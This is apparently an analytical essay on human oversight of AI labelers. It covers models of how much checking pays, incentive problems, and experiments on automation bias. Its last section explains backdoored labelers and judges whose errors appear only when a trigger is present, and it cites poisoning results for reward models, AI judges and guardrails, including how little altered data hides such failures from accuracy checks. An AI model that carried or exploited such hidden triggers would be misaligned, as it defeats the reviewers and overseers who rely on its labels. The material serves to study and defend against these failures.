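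## When checking less is a reasonable choice

A reviewer who opens one source in five is careless only if they should have opened more. In a 2000 criticism of the complacency experiments, Moray and Inagaki argued that researchers can call people complacent only after defining an optimal rate of checking and showing that people fell below it. A missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who divides their attention optimally among several displays will be looking elsewhere when some failures happen. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about aviation safety, quotes their objection to the word itself: "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when poor system design may be at fault.

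*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides a benchmark for dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the way with the lowest penalty was the same however reliable the automation was. By this benchmark, people in earlier experiments who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to explain as growing complacency.

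The benchmark for how much to check depends on which penalties the model includes. In a simple model of label review, the best amount of checking falls steeply as the labeler improves, unlike in the flight model.

### How much checking is worth its cost

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, describe a labeler that is wrong with probability *p* and a reviewer who puts effort *e* into each label. If the label is wrong, the reviewer finds and corrects the error with probability *q*(*e*). The final label is wrong only if the labeler makes an error and the reviewer misses it, so the final accuracy is

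1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)).

In the model, more effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and reviewers never reject a correct label. Leaving out these false alarms makes checking look better than it is, because a reviewer who rejects many correct labels creates work for someone else.

Suppose that *q*(*e*) = 1 − exp(−*e*/10), with *e* in seconds, so that 10 seconds of checking catches 63% of errors and 20 seconds catches 86%. Catching an error is worth $10, and attention costs half a cent a second, or $18 an hour. The expected net benefit of checking one label is then

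10*p*(1 − exp(−*e*/10)) − 0.005*e*.

Checking is worthwhile until another second of it earns less than half a cent. That point comes when *p* · exp(−*e*/10) = 0.005, so the best checking time is *e* = 10 ln(200*p*) seconds, or zero if *p* is 0.5% or less.

| Labeler's error rate | Best effort per label | Errors caught | Wrong labels left per 1,000 | Cost of attention per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
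| 10% | 30 seconds | 95% | 5 | $150 |
| 1% | 7 seconds | 50% | 5 | $35 |
| 0.5% | None | None | 5 | $0 |

A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each label at a 1% error rate would catch 9.5 of the 10 errors in 1,000 labels. Catching them would be worth $95, but the reviewer's time would cost $150. If these figures are right, a reviewer who cuts back to seven seconds per label is serving the project's interests, even though half of the errors get through.

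In this example, every row ends with five wrong labels per 1,000, because the reviewer stops when the remaining errors are too few to justify more searching. As the labeler's error rate falls from 10% to 0.5%, the project's spending on the reviewer's attention falls to zero, but the dataset gets no cleaner.

Tools that speed up checking make the dataset cleaner. If a tool let reviewers do in five seconds the checking that used to take ten, the best time to spend on each label at a 1% error rate would still be about seven seconds, but reviewers would catch three-quarters of the errors instead of half.

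### Paying someone else to pay attention

The calculation so far treats the reviewer and the project as one party. In practice, the reviewer does the work, while the project gets the benefit and can't directly see how hard the reviewer tried. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied what happens when a firm has to motivate this hidden effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes their "human-AI contracting paradox," in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

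To see why, suppose the project pays the reviewer *R* dollars for every label that ends up correct. Effort changes the reviewer's pay only when the labeler was wrong, so it adds an average of *R* · *p* · *q*(*e*) per label. To keep the reviewer in the example spending seven seconds on each label, *R* has to be $1 when the error rate is 10%, $10 when it is 1% and $100 when it is 0.1%. Nearly all of that money goes to the reviewer for labels that were already correct.

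In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon explains that workers put in less effort because they rationally conclude that a careful review is unlikely to find anything. A firm whose reviewers do this may limit or delay its use of AI, let the AI work alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

Yin and colleagues proved a more general result, which they call incentive collapse, and they treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of it. If pay is proportional to observed accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. They also considered any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the final labels, including random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and comparisons with other reviewers. For a reviewer who values each dollar equally, the required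 payment still grows at least in proportion to log(1/*p*), which is slower but has no upper limit as the labeler approaches perfection.

The proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that they know the labeler's error rate and how effort affects their chance of catching an error. It also assumes that the project can't fine them and that one payment rule must sustain their effort at every error rate. A team that can redesign the rule whenever the labeler improves can avoid the explosion in cost, at least on paper. For example, it could offer a prize for each error-free batch, with 100 labels in a batch at a 1% error rate and 1,000 at 0.1%. In the worked example, this would keep reviewers at seven seconds for about 10 cents a label at either error rate. However, someone would have to establish the right answer for every label in the batches the team judged.

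The assumption that only money matters is also doubtful. The radiologists described earlier found most of the rare cancers in the clinic, presumably without extra pay for each one. But a label reviewer who never learns what a dataset was used for has less reason to worry about the harm a miss could do.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. The reward for effort then depends on how often the team plants errors rather than on the labeler's error rate. If the team planted errors in 5% of labels and paid $2 for each correction, the reviewer in the example would spend seven seconds on each label and earn an average bonus of 5 cents a label, however accurate the labeler was.

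Reviewers must not be able to recognize the planted errors without checking the labels. The team can create errors by altering correct AI labels, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce unnatural mistakes. It can also reuse real mistakes that people corrected in the past, which look more natural but include only errors that somebody noticed. Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data by assuming that reviewers respond to pay as the model predicts, so their results don't show that real reviewers would.

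Oversight also costs less when reviewers know where an AI makes its mistakes. Wharton reports that organizations benefit when an AI is reliably good at some tasks and reliably bad at others. Suppose a labeler's average error rate is 1%, but all of its errors fall in a known tenth of the labels, where the rate is 10%. The reviewer can spend 30 seconds on each label in that tenth and skip the rest, which catches 95% of the errors for $15 per 1,000 labels. If the reviewer didn't know where the errors were, catching half of them would cost $35 per 1,000 labels.

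### When reviewers misjudge the labeler

Reviewers can choose the right amount of checking only if they know how good the labeler is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited time who chooses how much effort to put into each project. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a better AI improves their joint performance, because the worker can spend less time on each project and complete more. If the worker overrates the AI, they put in too little effort, and over some range a better AI makes joint performance worse. If the worker underrates the AI, a better AI still improves joint performance, but more slowly.

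The same thing can happen in the label example. A reviewer who correctly believes that a labeler is wrong 10% of the time checks its work and leaves five wrong labels per 1,000. The team then switches to a labeler that is wrong 2% of the time, but the reviewer believes it is wrong only 0.5% of the time and stops checking. Now 20 wrong labels per 1,000 get through, four times as many as before, even though the new labeler makes a fifth as many errors.

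Ordinary experience can lead reviewers into this mistake. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions that must review large volumes of AI output observe only the errors their reviewers detect. If the labeler's error rate is 1%, a reviewer who spends seven seconds per label catches half the errors and so sees a rate of 0.5%. If they take that as the true rate, the formula gives an optimal effort of zero.

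In the worked example, a reviewer who keeps adjusting their effort to the errors they catch will eventually give up checking if the true error rate is below 2%. But checking is worthwhile at any rate above 0.5%, so between those two rates the reviewer gives up too soon, even though they are reasoning sensibly from their own record. An independent estimate of the error rate, from labels with known answers, would prevent this.

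The effort model also assumes that the reviewer's skill stays the same. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, treats the ability to catch an AI's mistakes as something that fades unless people keep working through cases themselves. In that model, the share of cases they must work through to maintain their skill is

*h* = γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ governs how fast people learn and γ how fast they forget. As failures become rarer, *h* rises toward 1, because people learn only from failures. Bauer's estimate is 75% for software development, where the assumed failure rate is 30%, and 92% for radiology, where it is 10%.

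These estimates depend on the assumption about learning, which a labeling team could weaken by training reviewers on old errors. Some evidence suggests that skill fades. Bauer cites an observational study of experienced doctors performing colonoscopies without AI. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they had been exposed to AI assistance and in 22.4% afterward. Other researchers have disputed that AI caused the drop. If skill fades, when a reviewer saves time by checking less now, each second of their checking will be less effective later, and the worked example leaves out that loss.

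### When a few errors cost far more than the rest

The calculation has so far assumed that every error costs $10. Now suppose that, in addition to the 1% of labels with ordinary errors, another 0.1% have errors that cost $10,000 each and are just as easy to find. The labeler's accuracy falls only from 99% to 98.9%. But the expected loss from approving a label unread rises from 10 cents to $10.10, nearly all of it from the rare errors. The best effort becomes

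*e* = 10 ln(202) ≈ 53 seconds,

which catches 99.5% of errors of both kinds. A reviewer who continues to spend seven seconds saves about $230 worth of attention per 1,000 labels and lets through about $5,000 in additional losses.

A reviewer who knows only the labeler's past accuracy cannot tell that 53 seconds is now the right amount of time. Even if the correct labels were known, it would take about 40,000 of them to distinguish an error rate of 1.1% from one of 1% with reasonable confidence, and the error rate does not measure how much each error costs. Personal experience is no better a guide, because a reviewer who spends seven seconds on each of 1,000 labels has a 61% chance of catching none of the costly errors. A reviewer who does catch one may mistake it for an ordinary $10 error.

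The serious errors may also be harder to find. If they took six times as long to detect, a reviewer who spent seven seconds on each label would catch only 11% of them, and the best review time would rise to about three and a half minutes per label.

Workers in more dangerous jobs have made similar judgments from short records. Aerossurance describes a near miss involving British railway workers close to Doncaster in May 2015. Because nothing had happened when they walked back from their work site along a line open to trains, they assumed it would be equally safe to do the same after lunch. The whole team later agreed that complacency had been a factor, but they had also estimated the risk poorly, since one uneventful walk is very weak evidence about a rare and disastrous event.

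Estimating the harm of each wrong label separately is a simplification. Wrong labels do far more harm to a reward model when many of them share a feature, so the harm from missing one depends on how many others like it get through. A reviewer who sees one label at a time cannot judge this.

The size of the dataset also matters. Naito argues that where errors can cause severe harm, the tolerable level depends on the number of serious failures, not the average rate. Naito's examples, such as patent applications and court filings, come from institutions that can't control how much material they receive, while a labeling team can choose the size of its dataset. Even so, if a team expands from 1 million labels to 10 million and the share of costly errors that get through falls by half, five times as many costly errors will get through.

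A reviewer who knows only that the labeler is 99% accurate and that past errors have cost about $10 each has good reason to spend seven seconds checking. If the reviewer has reason to suspect a 1% chance that the labeler makes the $10,000 errors at the rate above, the best checking time doubles to 14 seconds, and at a 10% chance it rises to 31 seconds. That suspicion has to come from something other than the labeler's accuracy record, such as how developers trained the labeler or who could have tampered with it. The people running the project are more likely than the reviewer to know these things.

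## Experiments with people reviewing AI labels and recommendations

The effort models assume that reviewers know roughly how good a labeler is and adjust their checking to match. Several recent experiments have tested what people do when a real or simulated AI offers them an answer. Participants checked figures, résumés, quotations and student work, tasks much closer to label review than watching a clock or flying a simulator.

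### Checking figures that an AI extracted

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers wrote the claims themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. They based the errors on the kinds of mistakes language models had made on the same task.

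Each participant saw ten tables. The first three claims were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. The researchers scored only the remaining seven, of which four were wrong. They call accepting a wrong claim (a miss) undercorrection and rejecting a correct one (a false alarm) overcorrection.

| Error in the AI's figure | Caught | Missed (undercorrection) |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled number, such as two confused digits | 82% | 18% |
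| Number from the wrong year or scope | about 77% | about 23% |
| Number that broke a rule in the definitions | 31% | 69% |

Participants missed about a third of the errors overall, assuming the seven scored tables contained one misspelling, one wrong year, one wrong scope and one broken rule.

The 69% figure is surprising because the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. Most participants (79%) also rejected a correct claim about the phone company BlackBerry. Judging it required knowing that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Participants spent about as long on wrong claims (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds).

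Participants seem to have missed these errors because they lacked the knowledge to apply the rules, which is a problem of sensitivity. Rarity and session length can't explain the misses, because most of the scored claims were wrong and the ten tables took only about nine minutes. A team whose reviewers miss this kind of error would gain more from training or specialist reviewers than from breaks.

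### Extra work and bonuses

Some participants had to enter the correct number whenever they rejected a claim. They made fewer corrections, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct claims. In signal detection terms, their criterion became more conservative. Many review tools similarly add work by requiring a written reason for every objection.

The extra work did not reduce accuracy, which was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Some of the objections people dropped must have been mistaken, perhaps including objections to the BlackBerry figure. But the requirement would still hurt a team that cares more about misses than false alarms. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the claims and another correct the rejected ones, so that objecting takes no more work than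 approving.

Half of the participants also competed for a £0.75 bonus, which went to the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on misses, false alarms or accuracy. This was a weak test of whether pay improves checking, because the average participant could expect to win only 7.5 pence on top of a £1.95 fee. The researchers also point out that more motivation can't help people who don't know the answer. The bonuses that Yin and colleagues propose for catching planted errors wouldn't help those people either.

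### First impressions and attitudes toward AI

The experiment varied the first three claims to test whether people quickly learn how far to trust an AI. If they do, participants who first saw three correct claims should later have missed more errors than those who first saw three wrong ones. The two groups did not differ meaningfully in misses, false alarms or accuracy. With almost 2,800 participants, the experiment should have detected a large effect.

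Three correct claims are weak evidence of quality, so perhaps they should not have changed anyone's behavior. An AI with 90% accuracy will get three claims in a row right 73% of the time, and one with 99% accuracy will do so 97% of the time. Three wrong claims are much stronger evidence, since an AI with 90% accuracy would start with three wrong claims only one time in a thousand. But people can learn from errors only if they notice them, and these participants missed many.

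The result therefore counts against the idea that reviewers form a lasting opinion of a labeler within a few items. It doesn't rule out slow learning over hundreds of labels, which is presumably how complacency about a good labeler develops. In the flight simulator experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the difference between steady and changing automation took about 20 minutes to appear, more than twice as long as this whole task.

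Participants' prior attitudes mattered more than the AI's early performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with less favorable views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants who had not taken the survey performed like those with more favorable views.

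Beck and colleagues suggest that AI developers may miss errors when they evaluate their own systems, because they probably like AI more than most people do. However, the researchers only measured attitudes and did not change them, so something else about the skeptics could explain their results. The skeptics also rejected more correct claims. This reduced their accuracy only slightly when four of seven claims were wrong, but it would reduce it more with a very accurate labeler.

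### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Changing the AI's accuracy is a more direct test of the third premise, that people catch fewer errors as the labeler becomes more reliable. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) reports an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates had the mathematical ability for a software job. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so their mathematical ability was known.

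One group of recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and they were told roughly how accurate it was. Everyone reviewed four applications alone and eight more under their assigned condition, with feedback on all twelve. The main results come from the last 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. All recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

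| AI's accuracy | Advice followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| 100% (described as over 99%) | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, who spent about as long as those with no AI. Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can make people less attentive, but it would be at least as accurate to say that the worse AI made people work harder. The two AI groups did not differ reliably in how many times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, another measure of effort.

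The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point difference between the groups with the 75% and 85% AIs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The advantage of the worse AI was clearer on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, but it was still borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes people caught. A recruiter is right after following good advice or rejecting bad advice, so we can estimate from the table how often recruiters rejected wrong recommendations (hits) and right ones (false alarms). Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI rejected about 95% of its wrong recommendations and 31% of its right ones. Those with the 85% accurate AI rejected about 52% and 22%.

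The hit rate fell from 95% to 52%, as the third premise predicts, but the two AIs also made different mistakes. People who judge only 72% of candidates correctly on their own would be unlikely to spot 95% of an AI's mistakes unless many of those mistakes were easy to see. A fair comparison would show both groups the same wrong recommendations. The better AI also made wrong recommendations less often, so the low-prevalence effect might account for some of the difference.

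Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the more obvious lesson is to remove the recruiters. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time alone, but the recruiters reviewing its recommendations lowered that to about 74%. By the estimates above, for every 100 applications, they corrected about 8 of its 15 mistakes but overruled about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. With the 75% AI, their corrections and errors canceled out.

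Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic that the difference in time and effort would. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the worse one as performing "well" with "some mistakes." Recruiters may have responded to this wording more than to the percentages.

Collins's main objection is hard to answer if all errors are equally harmful, because letting people overrule a good AI labeler will probably make the dataset worse on average. Human review might still be worth paying for if reviewers caught a few unusually harmful errors, or if someone else settled their objections before any label changed.

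### Too little trust in a confident AI

Some recruiters had been told that their AI was almost always right, and had seen eight pieces of feedback consistent with that. They still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, so being told about a near-perfect record doesn't make everyone accept whatever an AI recommends. Every rejection was wrong because this AI made no mistakes, which also means the experiment can't show whether the recruiters would have caught one.

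*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a similar reluctance in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was confident that a statement was true or false, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it.

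The cause was overconfidence. Participants gave roughly the right weight to the AI's estimate but too much to their own judgment. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, which is consistent with the third premise, but this only slightly reduced the quality of their judgments. A reviewer who behaved this way would dispute more correct labels, and probably catch more wrong ones, than one who deferred to the AI as much as its accuracy justified.

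Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design a way of dividing the work between people and the AI, then tested it in a second experiment. The best arrangement accepted the AI's answer automatically when the AI was confident and sent the other statements to people. Showing people the AI's estimate for those statements added almost nothing.

The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, the best arrangement would still send a substantial share of statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This supports Collins's objection.

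The design depends on the AI's confidence being calibrated, meaning that 95% of the statements it rates as 95% likely to be true are true. If the AI were confident but wrong about one narrow group of inputs, the design would accept those labels without anyone seeing them.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may judge an item differently from one who doesn't. The cleanest test would have the same person judge the item before and after seeing the answer. The closest available evidence compares separate groups of people, and it suggests that the answer can strongly influence their judgments when the right label is debatable.

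In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 online workers labeled quotations from community conversations. The main dataset had 200 quotations from New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and vaccines, and 20 possible labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism." Five people labeled each quotation, and the researchers counted a label if at least three of the five chose it.

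People who had not seen GPT-4's labels chose 40% of them, while people who had seen them chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose was 8% when they worked without the labels and 38% when the labels were already highlighted on the screen.

GPT-4's suggestions changed the impression the dataset gave of the community. People applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotations without help and to 19 with the suggestions, which made it appear to be one of the more common reasons for getting vaccinated.

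GPT-4's suggestions also made its performance look much better. Schroeder and colleagues measured that performance with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the right labels and adds fewer wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The second score mostly reflects how readily people accepted those suggestions.

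The people who saw suggestions were not obviously careless. They took longer per quotation than those who didn't (66 to 79 seconds, compared with 54), though they spent part of that time answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They did no worse on test questions with clear answers, and they felt more confident. Some may have accepted a suggestion because it pointed out a theme they had overlooked, in which case the AI improved their work. Without agreed right answers, the experiment can't distinguish this from automation bias.

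In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a grading task that had a right answer. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The work had five answers, each already marked as correct or incorrect. A fair score was 8 when four answers were correct and 2 when only one was. Some teachers read that the suggestion came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI.

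When the suggested score was too low, teachers' final scores were an average of 1.4 points from the fair score if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After statistical adjustment, the distance from the fair score was 22% larger with the supposed AI. When the suggested score was too high, its supposed source made no reliable difference.

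The suggested score was 3 points off, so on average about half of the error remained even when the suggestion supposedly came from a colleague. A wrong answer can therefore pull people toward it whether or not an AI produced it. The direction of the error seems to affect how much extra weight people give an AI's answer, so label reviewers may accept an AI's harsh ratings more readily than its generous ones.

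Teachers rated the AI less favorably than the colleague but still corrected less of its harsh error, so their opinions of the AI don't fully explain the difference. Younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers deferred most, which fits Beck and colleagues' finding that people who like AI miss more of its errors.

Hiding the AI's answer keeps a reviewer's judgment independent, but it doesn't guarantee a better final label. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that collecting people's own judgments and combining them optimally with the AI's would add almost nothing to their preferred arrangement. Independent judgments are most useful for measuring how often the labeler is wrong, since seeing its answers can bias the measurement.

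### Showing reviewers where the AI is unsure

Reviewers may also look in the wrong places. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 120 people corrected boxes that an AI had drawn around objects in driving images. One group saw box borders colored on a scale from blue, where the AI was sure of the box's position, to red, where it was unsure. The other participants saw no such colors.

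The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the true box by the total area the two covered. The AI's boxes averaged 86.9%. Human corrections raised the average to 88.3% without color cues and 89.0% with them, so the cues increased the benefit of human review by about half. People with cues were also faster, taking 24.8 seconds per image instead of 26.7, although the evidence for this difference was weaker.

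Without cues, people tended to adjust boxes that already fit well and leave the uncertain ones alone. They edited the uncertain boxes more often when they had cues, and the benefit was greatest on harder images. Some of the errors they had been leaving were therefore fixable once they knew where to look.

A badly placed box gets a blue border if the AI's uncertainty about it is low, so these cues could mislead reviewers as the failed highlighting did in the air traffic control experiment. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues tested ordinary errors from an ordinary detector, and uncertainty is a reasonable guide to such errors.

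### Rare errors, long sessions and errors with a pattern

Most of these experiments were short, and their participants saw many more errors than someone reviewing a highly accurate labeler would. The times below are averages or estimates based on the average time per item.

| Experiment | Items per person | Time | How often the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 10 | about 9 minutes | 57% of scored items |
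| Dell’Acqua | 44 | about 15 to 22 minutes | 0%, 15% or 25% |
| Schroeder and colleagues | about 20 | 35 minutes | No agreed right answers |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1 | One exercise | Every time |
| Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues | 15 | about 6 minutes | Most boxes slightly imprecise |

They therefore provide little evidence for or against the first premise, that detection falls over a session. Dell’Acqua compared the first 16 scored applications with the last 16 and found almost no difference in accuracy. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent 12.5 seconds more per application than recruiters with no AI in the first half, and 7.8 seconds more in the second. But each half lasted only five to eight minutes, and the recruiters might have become more efficient.

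The second premise, that people miss more errors when errors are rare, is also largely untested here. Testing it at realistic error rates requires people to review many labels. The 2,784 people who checked emissions figures judged about 11,000 wrong claims in the scored tables, but they would have judged fewer than 200 if 1% of the claims had been wrong. At a 1% error rate, measuring one reviewer's hit rate on even 20 errors would take 2,000 labels, or about 27 hours of work at 48 seconds a label.

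Most of these labelers also did not make errors that followed a hidden pattern. The closest case to that is a hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in which 528 people screened candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI models that favored candidates by race. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), people showed little bias when they chose without AI suggestions. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its choices around 90% of the time.

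This rate of agreement is higher than that of any group of recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, even the group whose AI was always right. The tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but a bias can be harder to reject than a factual error because each choice may look defensible on its own. The bias in this experiment was at least tied to a feature that people know to watch for in hiring. Reviewers have no such warning when a labeler's errors depend on a feature that nobody associates with unfairness.

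## Labels that are wrong only when a trigger is present

An ordinary feature of the input, such as a company's name or a turn of phrase, can set off a labeler's errors. Security researchers call such a feature a trigger, and a model that misbehaves only when the trigger is present a backdoored model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that answers questions about capital cities. When a user suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, the model normally still gives the right one. If a certain phrase comes before the question, it agrees with whatever the user suggested. Without the phrase, its accuracy stays at about 88%, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to find the problem.

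*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) defines a backdoor by what an attacker wants, which is a chosen response to inputs with the trigger and normal responses to all others. The trigger may be a word, a writing style or a sentence structure. Trigger-dependent corruption is the same pattern in a labeler, but it can arise without an attacker. The wrong labels do the same damage to training in both cases.

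### How it differs from other errors

Suppose a labeler chooses between two summaries, A and B, of each post, and some posts name a certain company. The table shows how four faulty labelers might label the same six posts, with wrong labels in bold. Real error rates would be far lower.

| Post, in order | Names the company? | Longer summary | Correct label | Honest error | Uniform bias toward length | Gradual drift | Trigger-dependent corruption |
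|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | Yes | B | A | A | **B** | A | **B** |
| 3 | No | A | B | B | **A** | B | B |
| 4 | No | B | B | **A** | B | B | B |
| 5 | Yes | B | B | B | B | **A** | **A** |
| 6 | No | B | A | A | **B** | **B** | A |

The honest error on post 4 is unrelated to the company, the length or the date. The biased labeler always picks the longer summary, so any reasonably large sample of ordinary posts would reveal the bias. The drifting labeler starts out accurate and gets worse, perhaps because someone updated the model behind it, and comparing early and late labels would show the change. The corrupted labeler is wrong only on posts that name the company. It gives the same wrong label as the biased labeler on post 2 and the same wrong label as the drifting labeler on post 5, so neither post is enough to identify the cause.

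Honest errors can be hard to tell apart from triggered ones in practice, because they cluster too. A labeler that is poor at judging code makes most of its mistakes on code. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) separates deliberate flips of preference labels from random noise, which it attributes to annotation mistakes and a shortage of experts, but a weakness at code fits neither category well. A better test is to change only the suspected feature. If replacing the company's name throughout the post and both summaries reverses the label, the name determined the label.

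### Why overall accuracy hardly moves

Let *a* be the labeler's accuracy on ordinary inputs, *b* its accuracy on inputs with the trigger, and *t* the share of inputs that carry the trigger. Its overall accuracy is

(1 − *t*)*a* + *tb*.

If the labeler is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs and wrong on every triggered one, and 0.1% of inputs carry the trigger, its overall accuracy is 98.9%. In 100,000 labels, it makes 999 errors on ordinary inputs and 100 on triggered ones. An uncorrupted labeler would make 1,000 errors, and few teams would investigate a difference that small.

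The drop can be smaller still for preference labels. A labeler that always favors the summary that flatters the company is right whenever that summary is better. If the flattering summary is better half the time, overall accuracy is 98.95%. If the team measures accuracy on a benchmark that contains no triggered inputs, it will see no drop.

### Experiments with judges and preference data

Researchers have made models that fail only when a trigger is present by tampering with different points in the training pipeline. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, trained reward models on preferences from a simulated dishonest annotator, who marked the more harmful of two answers as better whenever the prompt contained a secret word. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, corrupted the training data of an AI judge so that it overrated answers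 containing a trigger. They attacked a guardrail, a model that screens prompts for toxic content, in a similar way.

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, edited the judge's written instructions without changing its training. The edits kept the judge accurate on a benchmark but made it worse in another domain, so the domain acted as the trigger. The table gives their largest effect.

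| Study | What the researchers altered | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 0.5% of the preference data | Reward model prefers the safer answer 42.5% of the time, down from 73.3% | 74.5%, up from 73.1% |
| Tong and colleagues, judge | 1% of the judge's training data | Average score of 4.6 out of 5, up from 1.4 | Agreement with another AI judge about 5 points lower, from 42.5% |
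| Tong and colleagues, guardrail | 10% of the guardrail's training data | 83% of toxic prompts labeled safe, up from 45% | 92.7% accurate, as before |
| Ding and colleagues | The judge's instructions only | 54.7% accurate, down from 82.6% | 70.6% accurate, up from 68.6% |

The result for the 1–5 judge is weak evidence that such corruption stays hidden. The judge was already unreliable before the corruption, and the test had only 80 prompts, so a drop of five percentage points represents four prompts. The test also let the simulated attacker control the labels and choose which items to alter. When the attacker could plant text but not choose its labels, one kind of trigger raised the average score from 1.3 to 2.3 and two others did not raise it, even with 10% of the data altered. The other three rows are more convincing because accuracy without the trigger was higher and either barely changed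 or improved.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 45 papers, concludes that a judge's benchmark performance alone cannot guarantee its integrity. Adding more judges may not help much either. When Ding and colleagues took a majority vote of three judges, the 27.9-point loss in the table fell only to 25.7 points.

### How much corruption it takes

The argument's fourth premise is that labels that are wrong only when a trigger is present are rare and appear in an otherwise reliable record. These experiments support the claim that the record is reliable, but it is less clear that the wrong labels can be rare and still do harm.

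In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, altering 212 of about 42,500 comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward model. The language model trained with that reward model was much harder to corrupt. The secret word reliably produced harmful answers only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were altered. The researchers assumed that nobody checked the labels and that both stages of training used the same prompts.

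*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that learn directly from preference pairs, without a reward model. With 10% of the pairs altered, the models learned the altered preference, but it only partly carried over to their answers to new prompts. Estimates of how much data an attacker must alter or add vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which altering 0.5% of preference data, or flipping 0.3% of labels, was enough. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* cites a proof that an attacker who adds comparisons to a dataset may need to add many.

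If corruption has to reach 5% of labels to affect the final model, a reviewer will see a wrong label about once in every 20 items, which is not rare. If 0.3% is enough, a reviewer will see one about once in every 333. How often reviewers see the trigger depends on how common it is in the data the judge later labels, not on how much of the judge's own training data someone altered, such as the 1% in the *BadJudge* experiment.

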